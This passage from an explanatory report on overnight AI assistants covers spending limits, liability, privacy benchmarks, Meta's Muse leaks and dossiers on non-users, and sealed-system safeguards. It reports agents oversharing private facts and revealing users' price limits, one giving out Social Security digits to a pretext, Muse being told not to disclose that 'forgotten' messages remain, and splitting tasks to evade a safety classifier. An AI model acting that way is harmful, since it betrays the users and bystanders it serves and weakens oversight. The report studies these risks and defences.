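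7. The harness stops everything after 300 actions, after three refusals in a row, or when the user presses stop on the phone.
8. By 7 am, the assistant reports what it finished, what it left undone and what needs a decision. The harness attaches its own record.

Each job also needs a boundary between what the assistant may finish and what it has to leave.

| Job | May finish overnight | Leaves until morning |
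|---|---|---|
| Lower the phone bill | Compare offers; ask for a lower price through the phone company's website; accept one if nothing else about the plan changes | Any new plan, minimum term or cancellation fee |
| Move the appointment | Book a time next week that is free in the calendar, then cancel Thursday's once the clinic has confirmed the new one | Any change of doctor or new fee; a booking page that requires cancelling first |
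| Buy the pump | Buy one new pump listed for the exact dishwasher model, at most $80 including tax and delivery, from a shop that accepts returns | A higher total, a used part or any doubt about the fit |

The harness, the card and the connected services can enforce limits on the hours, the tools, the number of actions and the total price. The model still has to judge whether an offer contains a minimum term and whether a pump fits. If the pump doesn't fit, the user would probably have to return it. The assistant can't take back a request for a lower price, but the request alone doesn't commit the user to anything. The main irreversible action left is cancelling Thursday's appointment, which the assistant does only after securing a replacement. With a dot, the pump purchase would have to wait for the user's security check.

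Few people would write these rules every evening, so the assistant could propose them from a template and the user could approve the whole set before bed. The approval screen should display the permissions that the harness will apply, because the model's description of them could be wrong.

### Who pays for a mistake

In the United States, the user will usually have to pay for an assistant's mistake unless the shop, bank or provider agrees to cover it. The relevant laws are older than these products, and courts have had little chance to apply them to personal assistants.

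Contract law generally holds people to deals that their software makes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The act lets individuals undo some errors they make with an automated system that gives them no chance to correct them. But many shops show a confirmation page, which may count as that chance, and it is unclear whether the protection covers an error by the individual's own software.

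Under agency law, a person who acts for a client and spends more than the client allowed may have to repay the difference. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. The user therefore cannot recover the money from an assistant, which has no legal existence of its own. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for giving a passenger misleading advice. It ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

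Payment rules protect users much better against thieves than against their own assistants. Federal law limits a customer's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but a use is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Under the official interpretation of the federal rules for debit cards and bank transfers, a customer who gives someone else access, such as a relative, is fully liable if that person exceeds the customer's instructions. This applies until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. A bank could argue that a user must bear the loss from an assistant's payment, either by the same reasoning or because the user made the payment with software.

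| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss in the United States |
|---|---|
| The assistant buys the wrong pump | The user, unless the shop accepts a return |
| The shop sends the wrong pump, or none | The shop, if the user disputes the charge in time |
| The assistant spends more than the user allowed | Probably the user, who gave it access to the card |
| A thief steals the credit card number and uses it | The bank or the shop, apart from at most $50 |
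| An outsider tricks the assistant into making a payment | Unsettled, but the user has a better claim than if the assistant made the mistake by itself |

ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for "eligible disputes", as Pogorelec notes, but a poor choice by the assistant is not necessarily eligible. The security check also gives the bank strong evidence that the user approved the purchase.

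An unwanted message can also harm the user. If the assistant accepts the phone company's offer in writing, the company can argue that the user accepted it. If the assistant makes a false statement, the consequences for the user may depend on what the user knew and how carefully they supervised the assistant. For example, filing a false police report is generally a crime only if the person knows that the report is false.

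The user could also seek compensation from the provider, whose terms probably limit the amount. OpenAI's general terms for US customers have capped its liability at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is larger. For someone who has paid $20 a month for a year, the cap would be $240, which would cover a useless dishwasher pump but probably not an unwanted two-year phone contract.

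## What does the assistant reveal to the people and companies it deals with?

Limits on tools and spending control what the assistant does overnight, but not what it writes to the clinic or the phone company. Current models often include more information in such messages than the task needs, even when nobody is attacking them. Running the assistant in a sealed cloud or on a home computer doesn't prevent this.

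### What each counterparty should learn

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to assistants, describing each transfer by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions attached. Changing any one of these can turn a proper transfer into a breach.

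The assistant may tell the clinic the reason for Thursday's medical appointment, because the clinic needs it to choose the right doctor and length of visit. The phone company has no use for it. If the clinic sold the same information to an advertiser, it would break the conditions under which the assistant shared it.

Neither company needs to know the user's salary. But a permanent ban on mentioning it would be too crude, because the phone company could reasonably ask about income if the user applied for a low-income discount. The assistant therefore has to decide whether to share a fact separately for each recipient and task.

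The highest price the user would pay for a phone plan fits the theory less neatly. It isn't intimate, but revealing it costs money.

People also disagree about which details are appropriate to share. Bagdasarian and colleagues had a Google model, Gemini Ultra, label which details suited which task. It labelled holiday preferences as appropriate for a job interview, on the grounds that an employer might need to plan shifts, but many applicants would object to sharing them.

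### How often models overshare from memory

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, avoided such disputes by counting only clear cases. They created 10 fictional people with an average of 147 recorded facts each, on topics such as health, money, housing and relationships. GPT-5 labelled the facts from the viewpoints of people with strong, moderate and little concern for privacy, and a label counted only if all three viewpoints agreed. Each model tested then received all of a person's facts as its memory and wrote messages for about 45 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged which facts each message revealed.

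The benchmark gives two scores. The violation score is the percentage of facts that the model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, counting only facts that should be withheld in at least one task. The completeness score, or coverage, is the average percentage of necessary facts that the model's messages included. A model that revealed nothing would score perfectly on violations and zero on coverage.

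| Model | Violation, % (lower is better) | Coverage, % (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| *Tested by Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025* | | |
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 | 25.1 | 56.6 |
| o3 | 38.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1 | 57.6 |
| *Listed by Hugging Face, August 2026* | | |
| Gemma4-31B | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| Muse Glimmer | 26.4 | 64.8 |
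| Qwen3.6-27B | 53.4 | 66.9 |

GPT-5's 25.1% is the share of facts that leaked at least once when the model answered every task five times, not the share of messages that leaked something. With one answer per task, the figure was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. Small risks add up, as they do for irreversible actions. If a fact has a 0.5% risk of leaking in each message, and the messages are independent, the chance that it leaks at least once reaches 63% after 200 messages, or under seven months for an assistant that sends one message a night.

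The newer small models did fairly well. Muse Glimmer's violation score was close to GPT-5's, and it included more of the necessary facts. Gemma4-31B leaked less than half as much as Muse Glimmer but left out nearly half of what the recipients needed. Hugging Face doesn't give the number of answers per task, so comparisons between the two halves of the table are rough. Meta's researchers also created the benchmark used to compare Meta's own model with the others. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) found labels missing from a large part of the released dataset, which makes results hard to reproduce.

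Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models tended to choose the right subject but include too much detail about it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it supplied 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. An assistant that did the same might answer the clinic's question about Thursday's appointment with the user's full medical history. Telling the models to protect privacy did not fix this, because they then shared nearly everything or nearly nothing. Violations also rose as memory held more personal information, as an assistant's memory would after months of use.

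Training a model to be more helpful can make it more likely to reveal private information. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that mentions an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *CI-Work*, a benchmark that tests workplace agents on office tasks, reports privacy violation rates from 15.8% to 50.9% among leading models.

Some secrets are spread across several facts in the assistant's memory. A calendar entry for the same hospital building every three weeks and a question about time off work may together reveal an illness the user never mentioned. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for hidden privacy risks that build up across sessions.

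### What a disclosed limit costs

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measures how well agents keep secrets while bargaining for someone. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 1,764 scenarios on topics such as bills, refunds, rents and second-hand sales. The agent has access to the worst terms the user would accept and to a memory that mixes useful facts with about five sensitive ones on average. Some scenarios also include strategic weaknesses, such as a deadline. The agent has up to ten turns to send messages and take actions such as making an offer or sharing a document.

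A script plays the other party in the negotiation. If the agent reveals the user's limit, the script offers exactly that amount and won't go any further. Liu could therefore run the same negotiation with and without one revealing sentence and measure the difference.

The 17 open-weight models stated the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. They revealed sensitive facts in 3% to 33% and strategic weaknesses in up to 13%. In one case, an internet company offered a $140 credit. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model overall, asked for $165 but added that the user wanted at least $145, and the user got $145.

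When agents revealed the user's limit, they usually did so without being asked. A counterparty scripted to extract secrets learned the limit only about one percentage point more often than a cooperative one did. Direct requests for other details could still succeed. Gemma-4-31B gave out the last four digits of a Social Security number when the counterparty asked for them "for security", although the negotiation did not require them.

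To measure the effect of disclosure, Liu scored each deal from 0 (the user's limit) to 1 (the best terms a faithful agent could get). A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70, but adding one sentence that stated the user's limit cut its average to zero. In a similar test of two language models, the sentence lowered the score by about 0.3 in the runs that allowed a clean comparison.

Suppose the user would pay up to $60 a month for the phone plan and the company could go as low as $45. A score of 0.70 would mean a price of $49.50. If the assistant revealed the user's limit, the price would rise to $60, an extra $126 a year. A real company might not charge the full $60, and Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. As in SovereignPA-Bench, all the models tested were open models using little or no extended reasoning, so the figures probably overstate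 how often the best current assistants would reveal a user's limit.

### Passing on only what the task needs

AirGapAgent removes unnecessary data before the conversation with the counterparty begins. For the medical appointment, it would work like this:

1. The user asks the assistant to move Thursday's appointment to next week.
2. One model, the minimiser, sees this request and the user's stored data, but nothing from the clinic. It selects the details the task needs, such as the name, date of birth and free times.
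3. A second model deals with the clinic and receives only those details.
4. If the clinic asks for something else, the second model can't supply it. The request goes to the user, who can approve that one detail.

The minimiser never receives the clinic's questions, so a clever question can't make it release more data. A false pretext can still get the second model to reveal all the data it has, but that data doesn't include the salary.

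Bagdasarian and colleagues tested AirGapAgent with 20 fictional users, each with 26 personal details, and eight tasks such as booking a restaurant table. On the easier part of the test, an ordinary agent using Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of the private details when the counterparty asked plainly, but only 45% when the counterparty invented a reason to share them, such as an alien invasion. AirGapAgent withheld 97% in both cases. When the questions were plain, it supplied 89% of the details the task needed, compared with 99% for the ordinary agent.

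The minimiser works much better when the request is specific. On the full set of tasks, AirGapAgent protected 97% of private details when given the specific task, but only 69% when given only the general area, such as health or scheduling. A request like "move Thursday's appointment to next week" is therefore safer than "sort out my health admin".

The models in that experiment date from early 2024, but newer agents still need this kind of protection. AgentDAM, a 2025 benchmark that Mireshghallah and colleagues discuss, found that web agents leaked unnecessary data during realistic multi-step tasks. A minimiser could also have kept personal details out of the optional form fields in SovereignPA-Bench.

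For an overnight assistant, the harness would have to restrict the second model's tools as well as its prompt, because if that model can search the whole inbox, it can find the salary again. The fourth step is also awkward while the user is asleep. The user could approve a short list of details for each errand before bed, along with the other permissions, and the assistant could leave any further questions until morning.

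### Checking messages before they leave

A separate checker can read each outgoing message and block it if it contains something the recipient shouldn't get. The check also covers text the assistant writes using information it legitimately holds. For example, a minimiser can't simply remove the user's price limit, because the assistant needs it to negotiate.

On one model, Qwen3.5-9B, Liu found that a software guard stopped nearly all deals the user had not authorised, but left disclosures unchanged because it did not inspect messages. Liu concludes that protecting secrets would require a filter on message content.

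The benchmark's scoring rules suggest what simple software could catch. They match exact values, such as an account balance or a diagnosis, and the user's limit when it appears in the same sentence as words like "the lowest we can accept". A checker built this way would be quick and predictable, but it would miss paraphrases such as "she was hoping to stay a little under sixty", which Liu acknowledges the benchmark doesn't count either. A second language model could catch more of them, but it would also make mistakes and might block a useful message.

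The checker has to take into account who will receive the message, because a date of birth is fine in the clinic's form but not in a product review. It also has to cover every route by which data can leave, including web addresses and uploaded files, which is where Muse's Sentinel failed in the NebuSec demonstration.

### Dividing memory by area of life

An assistant could also keep information about health, money, work and family in separate stores. The harness would open the health store for the clinic and the household store for the pump. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a boundary of this kind. The boundary determines what an audience may receive before the memories reach the model, and it doesn't depend on which model the assistant uses.

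Dividing existing memories into separate stores is difficult because one note often depends on another. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* tests whether reorganising memory without changing its contents reduces unwanted use of it. It uses the PersistBench benchmark rather than CIMemories because many CIMemories notes make no sense alone. One profile names a man and later refers to him only by pronouns. If the software puts the later note in a different store, the model may fail to connect it to him.

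Some facts also belong in two places. The appointment is a health matter, but it has to appear in the calendar the assistant checks before arranging a delivery. The delivery store could list it as "busy, 2 to 3 pm" and leave out the clinic's name.

Separate memory stores would keep a diagnosis from reaching the phone company. They would help less with the weakness Mireshghallah and colleagues found in GPT-5, which revealed facts that came from the relevant area but weren't needed. A practical assistant would need to divide its memory and then select only the necessary details from the relevant store.

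### Keeping secrets and finishing the task

Stricter secrecy often makes an assistant less useful. GPT-4o had the lowest violation score in the 2025 CIMemories tests and also the lowest coverage. In *CI-Work*, agents that did better at their office tasks often committed more privacy violations. When Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B instructions from another loyalty benchmark, it committed fewer breaches, but the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

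Much of this loss comes from withholding information that would help the user. In Liu's benchmark, the counterparty improves its offer when the agent shares relevant evidence, such as a recent receipt. The careful rule-based agent shared such evidence, never revealed a secret, and reached the right outcome without a serious breach in 92% of scenarios. It had some inside knowledge of how the benchmark worked, so 92% is an upper reference point, but the result shows that an agent can protect secrets and still get good outcomes. For the phone bill, the assistant should mention a rival's $48 offer but not reveal the $60 limit.

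Declining to answer a question can also reveal information. Suppose a phone company asks whether a customer has recently lost their job, and 10% of customers have. If the assistant declines for everyone who has lost a job and for 5% of the others, and answers "no" for the rest, the probability that a customer whose assistant declines has lost a job is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or about 69%. A company that deals with thousands of users of the same assistant could learn this pattern. If the assistant declines the question for every user, the probability stays at 10%, and the assistant doesn't have to lie.

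Offers can reveal a limit in the same way. If an assistant offers $40, $46, $49 and $50.50, each increase is half the last, and the company can calculate that the offers are approaching $52. As Liu notes, Barkha Rani has formalised this kind of leak. Rani proposes adding randomness to the negotiating policy. Another remedy is to raise each offer by the same amount whatever the limit is, so that the company learns the limit only if the assistant reaches it and stops.

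### How shared Muse pages became public

In October 2026, researchers at the security company Claroc found that strangers could open pages that Muse users had shared by link. Neither a minimiser nor a divided memory would have prevented this, because the users had chosen to share the pages. The links reached a much wider audience than many users probably intended.

TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) traces the exposure to the pages' web addresses. Muse gave each shared page an address containing a descriptive title and a random identifier too long to guess. But it put both in the hostname, the part of an address that a browser looks up in the domain name system (DNS) to find the server. Some companies collect records of these lookups and sell access to them. Once somebody opened a shared page, its full hostname could end up in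 those records.

*Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claroc researchers found more than 6,800 Muse addresses with one query of a commercial collection. The pages generally opened in an ordinary browser without a login. Muse's request that search engines and AI crawlers stay away did not block access to the pages or keep their addresses out of DNS records.

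Claroc inspected a few hundred of the pages at the 6,800 addresses and found most of them unremarkable. Others included a small-business owner's loan application, a marketing company's revenue review meant for its chief executive, and a property investor's report with addresses, mortgages and income. Claroc did not ask the owners whether they had meant to make these pages public. It found no evidence of misuse, but could not rule out that someone else had found the links first.

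Claroc told Meta about the problem on October 8, and Meta suspended sharing on October 20. A Meta spokesperson said that shared pages were open to anyone with the link and that the company would consider changing how people could discover those links. By October 23 Meta had fixed the flaw and restored the feature, according to Europa Press' *Meta reactiva la función de compartir contenido de Muse* (2026). Pages shared before the fix got new addresses, and visitors to an old address see a note telling them to ask the owner for the new link.

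Meta says the flaw affected only "artifacts" (the documents and other items that Muse creates), not shared chats. But TechSpot reports that Claroc's links opened conversations, even in private browser windows with no login.

The repair can't remove what other companies have already recorded. Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) reported that 40 pages no longer opened when tested after the suspension, but their addresses remained in the DNS records. Those addresses include the pages' titles, which often reveal what the pages were about.

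## How are other people protected when nobody can see inside the assistant?

The owners of the exposed Muse pages had chosen to use Muse, but their friends, relatives and colleagues had not, and an assistant may hold years of their messages too. Encryption that keeps the provider from reading the data would protect these people as well as the user. But it would also hide users who use the assistant to stalk, defraud or harass someone, because providers find such misuse largely by inspecting what users do.

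### What Muse records about people who do not use it

Muse keeps notes, updated hourly, on the people in its user's life, according to TIME, which reviewed the agent's internal instructions (*Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You*, 2026). The notes draw on the chats, messages and emails Muse has read, and cover how the user met each person, their shared interests and disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a WIRED report that the instructions call for a "page for every person in the user's life". Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, had extracted the instructions from Muse.

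Such notes can be useful. An assistant that knows two cousins have fallen out can avoid seating them together at a birthday dinner, as a good secretary would. But the assistant's notes, unlike the secretary's knowledge, are stored on a company's computers with similar notes from millions of other people. If ten friends of one person use Muse, Meta's machines may hold ten pages about that person. Meta says one user's agent cannot reach another's data, which should keep the ten pages separate, but Meta itself could break that promise.

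A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings and said that Muse remembers "information about others that you choose to share". Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that the people described cannot opt out. A friend can ask the user to make Muse forget something, but TIME found that forgetting it does not necessarily erase the message that contained it, and that Muse's instructions tell it not to mention that the message may remain. The fact could return if a later update draws on that message.

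Concern about "shadow profiles" of non-users predates AI agents. Scientific American's *Social Media Sites Can Profile Your Contacts* traces it to 2011, when an Ireland-based advocacy group made accusations against Facebook. Those profiles could start from an address book that someone else had uploaded. An assistant with access to an inbox can learn far more about the user's contacts than their names and phone numbers.

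Photos raise the same problem. In July 2026, Meta let users put any adult with a public Instagram account into AI-generated images without notifying that person, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Meta withdrew the feature three days after launch, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). People could complain about this feature because they could see it existed, but few will learn what a friend's assistant has written about them.

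The user can reduce the problem by limiting what the assistant reads. In the overnight example, the rule that restricts the inbox search to the phone company, the clinic and past pump orders also keeps friends' emails out of the assistant's prompts.

### What research says about assistants that involve others

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies and found 118 distinct cases in which an assistant built around one user created a risk by involving someone else. They identified five routes:

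- Several people use the same assistant. For example, members of a household share an account and can read each other's prompts.
- The assistant deals with other people for its user, such as by negotiating or asking colleagues for information.
- Separate users depend on the same hidden infrastructure. In one case, two users' sessions shared a temporary data store that did not distinguish between them.
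- The user's emails, photos and documents contain information about other people.
- A microphone or camera picks up people nearby, or the assistant's output affects them.

Muse's pages about friends belong to the fourth route, which researchers have studied relatively little. Chen and colleagues counted 123 roles that other people played in the 118 cases, and only eight were those of people whose information was in somebody else's data. That count reflects what researchers chose to examine, so it does not show that such harm is rare. One study in the review found that an agent could combine details scattered across messages, emails and calendars to infer sensitive facts about people connected to the user.

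Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups: recognising who is speaking, keeping each person's information separate, coordinating group plans, tracking whose authority the assistant acts under, and giving affected people notice and control. Of the 118 cases, 32 had a response that researchers had built or tested, 70 had one that was only proposed, and 16 had none.

The tested measures for protecting people who never use the assistant mainly limit what it captures, for instance by filtering out bystanders' voices or cropping video before upload. For information already in memory, researchers propose expiry dates, a record of each fact's source, and clear rules for correction and deletion. Chen and colleagues point out that if the software attaches every fact to the person it concerns, it can delete that person's information more reliably, but it also builds a better index of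 people.

### What data protection law gives a non-user

The law protects other people more in Europe than in the United States. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in similar form, does not apply to what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, such as keeping addresses. It does apply to companies that provide the tools for these activities, according to gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*. So a European whose dot remembers facts about friends is probably exempt, but OpenAI is not.

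Courts have read the household exemption narrowly. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that it did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. The exemption also does not cover someone who uses an assistant to run a business.

A company must tell people that it is using their information even if it has no direct relationship with them, according to *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. If it doesn't, this is "invisible processing", which people cannot challenge because they don't know about it. People also have rights to see the information, correct it, have it erased and object to its use, although each right has exceptions. The report, published in January 2026, is not formal guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*.

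These rights are hard to apply to an assistant's memory. A provider that notified everyone in a user's inbox would reveal that the user had an assistant reading it. European regulators have faced a similar problem with companies that collect web pages to train AI. Under their guidelines, notifying each person may count as disproportionate effort, but companies must still publish a detailed notice and offer a way to opt out before collection, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*. If regulators applied the same approach to assistants, a non-user could ask a provider in advance not to build a page about them, and the provider would have to keep a list of people to leave out.

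Access requests create another conflict. To answer the friend's request, the provider would have to search its customers' private notes for the friend's name, and handing over a page could expose the secrets of the user who owns it. The GDPR allows a company to withhold copies that would harm other people's rights, so the friend might get very little.

The strictest rules cover health, religion, sexuality and similar subjects. The ICO expects a company whose agent might infer such facts to have a specific legal ground for doing so. Explicit consent is one such ground, but the friend cannot easily give it because they have never dealt with the company. Spain's regulator also wants clear rules on what an agent's memory may store, why and for how long, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. Under such rules, it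 would be hard to defend keeping a page about every person in the user's life indefinitely in case it proves useful.

Meta released Muse in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law. California lets residents ask what a company has collected about them, but its general right to deletion covers only information collected from the person who asks, so it may not cover a friend's emails. American courts may soon have to consider bystanders in a related case, because people suing Meta over its camera glasses have added claims for bystanders who never agreed to be recorded, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*.

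The provider of a sealed assistant could not read the page about a non-user, which removes the largest danger. But it also could not find, correct or delete the page, and could at most forward a non-user's request to the user. If the assistant runs entirely at home for private purposes, non-users might have no legal claim against anyone, although no company would hold their data.

### How sealing hides misuse

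Suppose a man wants to find a former partner who has moved away. He asks the assistant to search old emails for her relatives' names, look through their public photos for places she visits, check property records, and write a friendly message to her new employer. Each request could be innocent on its own, but someone who saw them all, and the angry emails that came before them, would have reason to suspect stalking.

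The provider of an ordinary cloud assistant can look for such patterns by running automated checks on everything the assistant does, comparing accounts, and sending suspicious cases to staff. If the assistant runs in a TEE, the provider cannot read the data, so it can no longer see these patterns. If the assistant runs at home on an open model, the provider also cannot stop it, since the user can delete any safety software and retrain the model to refuse less.

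Researchers and companies have several ways to protect potential victims without restoring the provider's full view.

| Safeguard | What it reveals | Who sets the rules | How it could grow into surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier inside the sealed system | Nothing to the provider if it only blocks; the flagged text if it reports | The provider | A new version could report more subjects |
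| Required sign-off before the model runs | At most, that the system refused a request | Whoever controls the signing key | A government could order refusals on lawful subjects and demand the names of people refused |
| Statistics about groups | Approximate totals | The provider, which chooses what to count | Categories could become so narrow that a total describes one person |
| Account checks and rate limits | Identity, payment details, and the amount and time of use | The provider, or a law that requires identity checks | The provider could end up with a register of everyone who uses an assistant |
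| Defences at the receiving website | What the website already sees | Each website | Websites could require every visitor to prove who they are |

### Classifiers inside the sealed system

A classifier can read the user's request inside the TEE, where the text is readable anyway, and stop the assistant without telling anyone outside. Muse already has something close to this, because the separate models that screen for prompt injection also look for "frontier risk", Sheasha's term for severe dangers from advanced AI. They run outside the cell where the agent works, so a user who controls everything in the cell should not be able to switch them off. Meta could in principle keep them when it encrypts the whole VM.

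A classifier that reports sessions to the provider threatens privacy far more than one that only blocks them. Suppose a million people use a sealed assistant each night and 100 of them attempt something harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would flag 90 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged users would have attempted harm. If the classifier only blocks, about 1,000 innocent people find an errand unfinished in the morning, but if it reports, the provider's staff could read those people's private affairs every night.

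Remote attestation can help prevent a system that blocks text from being quietly changed to report it. If the provider publishes the software around the classifier, researchers can check that it has no route for sending flagged text out. Checking what the classifier looks for would be much harder. If a provider kept its classifier private, as Meta does with the models in WhatsApp's sealed system, it could start blocking questions about a protest, and outsiders would see only a new fingerprint.

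### Required sign-off before the model runs

Anthropic suggests a stricter version, in which the model could not run without a signature from a safety classifier. Anthropic mentions this only as a safeguard it may find necessary as models become more capable. In its research design, the loader, which decrypts each prompt, already accepts only programs that carry a signature from Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to review the code. A similar check on prompts might work like this:

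1. A classifier in the sealed system reads the prompt. If it finds nothing dangerous, it signs a fingerprint of that exact text.
2. The loader recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature.
3. If they match, the loader passes the prompt to the chip. Otherwise, the model never receives it.

With an ordinary classifier, a programming error or an insider might let a request bypass the check. Here the model stays encrypted until the loader decrypts it, so it can't produce an answer without the loader. Because the idea depends on keeping the model encrypted, it works only for closed models. Anyone who has downloaded Muse Glimmer, for example, can run it without a loader.

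An obvious way to evade the check is to split the task into steps. An assistant sends a new prompt at every step, and a step such as "find this employer's address" looks harmless alone. To detect the threat to the former partner in the example, the classifier needs the history of the task, and perhaps of earlier nights. The sealed system would then have to keep a lasting record of suspicion about its user.

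Whoever controls the signing key decides what the model may discuss. Anthropic is considering having outside parties run the key servers. They could then refuse to approve a classifier that blocked lawful subjects, but they would need to understand how the classifier behaves, and a government with power over them could still overrule them.

### Statistics about groups

A provider that cannot see individual cases could still track whether stalking requests are rising by having each assistant report weekly whether the classifier blocked one. The assistant would answer truthfully half the time and choose yes or no at random the other half, so a "yes" would not prove that a particular user had made such a request.

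If a share *p* of users made such a request, the expected share of "yes" answers is *p*/2 + 1/4. With a million users and *p* = 0.1%, the provider should get about 250,500 "yes" answers, compared with 250,000 if nobody had made one. But chance typically moves the total by about 430, so the 1,000 real cases are hard to detect. A sealed server could produce a more accurate count by adding up truthful answers and changing only the final total by a few units before releasing it, but users would have to trust the server's seal.

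Engineers can learn from a total that a new kind of misuse is spreading and that the classifier needs work, but they can't use it to identify a stalker or warn a victim, even if it is accurate.

The provider can also use the same channel for other purposes. According to TIME, Muse agents send Meta "shared lessons" after removing names and other identifying details. These lessons can include, for example, when Muse's nudges are most persuasive. Meta says it uses them to improve the product. Removing names also protects people less than adding noise to totals does, because a detailed lesson may still describe someone recognisable.

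### Account checks and rate limits

Fraudsters usually need many victims. If the sealed harness allowed 20 messages a day to people the user had never contacted before, one account would need 500 days to reach 10,000 people. The limit would not affect the three overnight errands, but it would not protect someone whose stalker sends five messages.

The fraudster could open 500 accounts, so rate limits work only if accounts are hard to obtain. A provider can ask for a payment card, a phone number or an identity document without seeing what the assistant does. It can also separate identity from use, as WhatsApp's anonymous credentials do, by giving each verified account a fixed number of anonymous passes a day. But the provider still knows who its customers are, and a government can ask for the list. People with the most reason to want privacy, such as those hiding from an abusive partner, may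 also be the most reluctant to hand over an identity document.

### Defences at the receiving website

Even when nobody can see inside the assistant, the services that receive its messages can still see them. An email company can filter fraud, a social network can limit friend requests, and a victim can block the sender and complain. Unlike the other defences, these also work against an attacker who runs an open model at home.

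But receiving websites can mistake a user's agent for an attacker. Joe Thomas, who runs a countertop business in South Carolina, let Muse post on his company's Facebook pages. Meta's content moderation then wrongly identified Meta's own agent as a hacker and disabled the pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026), which relays a 404 Media report. Thomas claims he lost at least $25,000 worth of work and is suing for $75,000. Other services may soon have to tell customers' agents from attackers. Axios names the restaurant booking service Resy among those preparing for many agents that repeatedly try to get tickets, services or goods for their users.

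Some harm never passes through a website that could recognise it. For example, a stalker can work out a victim's address from public records and a friend's photos, and send the victim nothing before turning up at their home.

### Should a private assistant ever report its owner?

Many defenders of private computing think that software holding someone's medical records, letters and half-formed thoughts should never inform on that person. A reporting channel built for one crime is easy to extend to others. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos bound for its cloud storage against a list of known child abuse images and that its staff would review accounts with enough matches. Security researchers objected that governments could make Apple add other images to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. An assistant's classifier would be more dangerous because it classifies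 content by meaning and could search for any subject someone can describe. Determined criminals could switch to open models, so the people still monitored would mainly be ordinary users.

Supporters of oversight argue that victims never agreed to the user's privacy settings. Unlike a diary, an assistant can search property records all night or write 10,000 convincing messages. Banks watch for money laundering even though most customers are honest, and an agent that can move money and impersonate people seems to deserve similar care. Controlling the strongest closed models can still help even though open models exist, because some criminals will use whatever is most convenient, and a more capable model may help them do things that an open one can't.

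A sealed check that refuses harmful requests and reports nothing seems the better default for a personal assistant. It stops some misuse, and a false alarm leaves a user's task undone without exposing their private information. Its main weakness is that a stalker can keep rephrasing a request without risking discovery. To limit this, the sealed software could suspend the assistant for a day after several refusals. The provider would see that the assistant had stopped but not what the user had asked.

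The case for compulsory sign-off is stronger when a single successful misuse could kill many people, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because no receiving website can undo the damage. By contrast, victims of fraud or harassment often find out, though sometimes too late. They can go to the police, and a court can order the user to hand over the assistant's log. The user may have deleted it by then, but the messages will still be in the victim's inbox.

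## Does the assistant serve its user or someone else?

An assistant can keep the user's secrets, stay within its permissions and harm nobody else, yet still choose a dishwasher pump because the shop put it at the top of the page. In experiments, models often depart from what the user asked for. The cause may be a bias the model learned in training, pressure from a website or counterparty, or an instruction from the provider. In all three cases, the user sees a recommendation with plausible reasons.

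### What a human agent would owe

The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as brokers. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the central rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, under which an agent must "act loyally for the principal's benefit". The principal is the person the agent acts for. Liu built SovereignNegotiation-Bench around five duties from this body of law. A human agent who took on the phone bill would owe the user:

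- **Loyalty:** seek the best deal for the user, and take no secret reward from the phone company.
- **Obedience:** stay within the authority the user gave, for example by not signing a two-year contract.
- **Confidentiality:** keep the user's private facts and price limit from the company.
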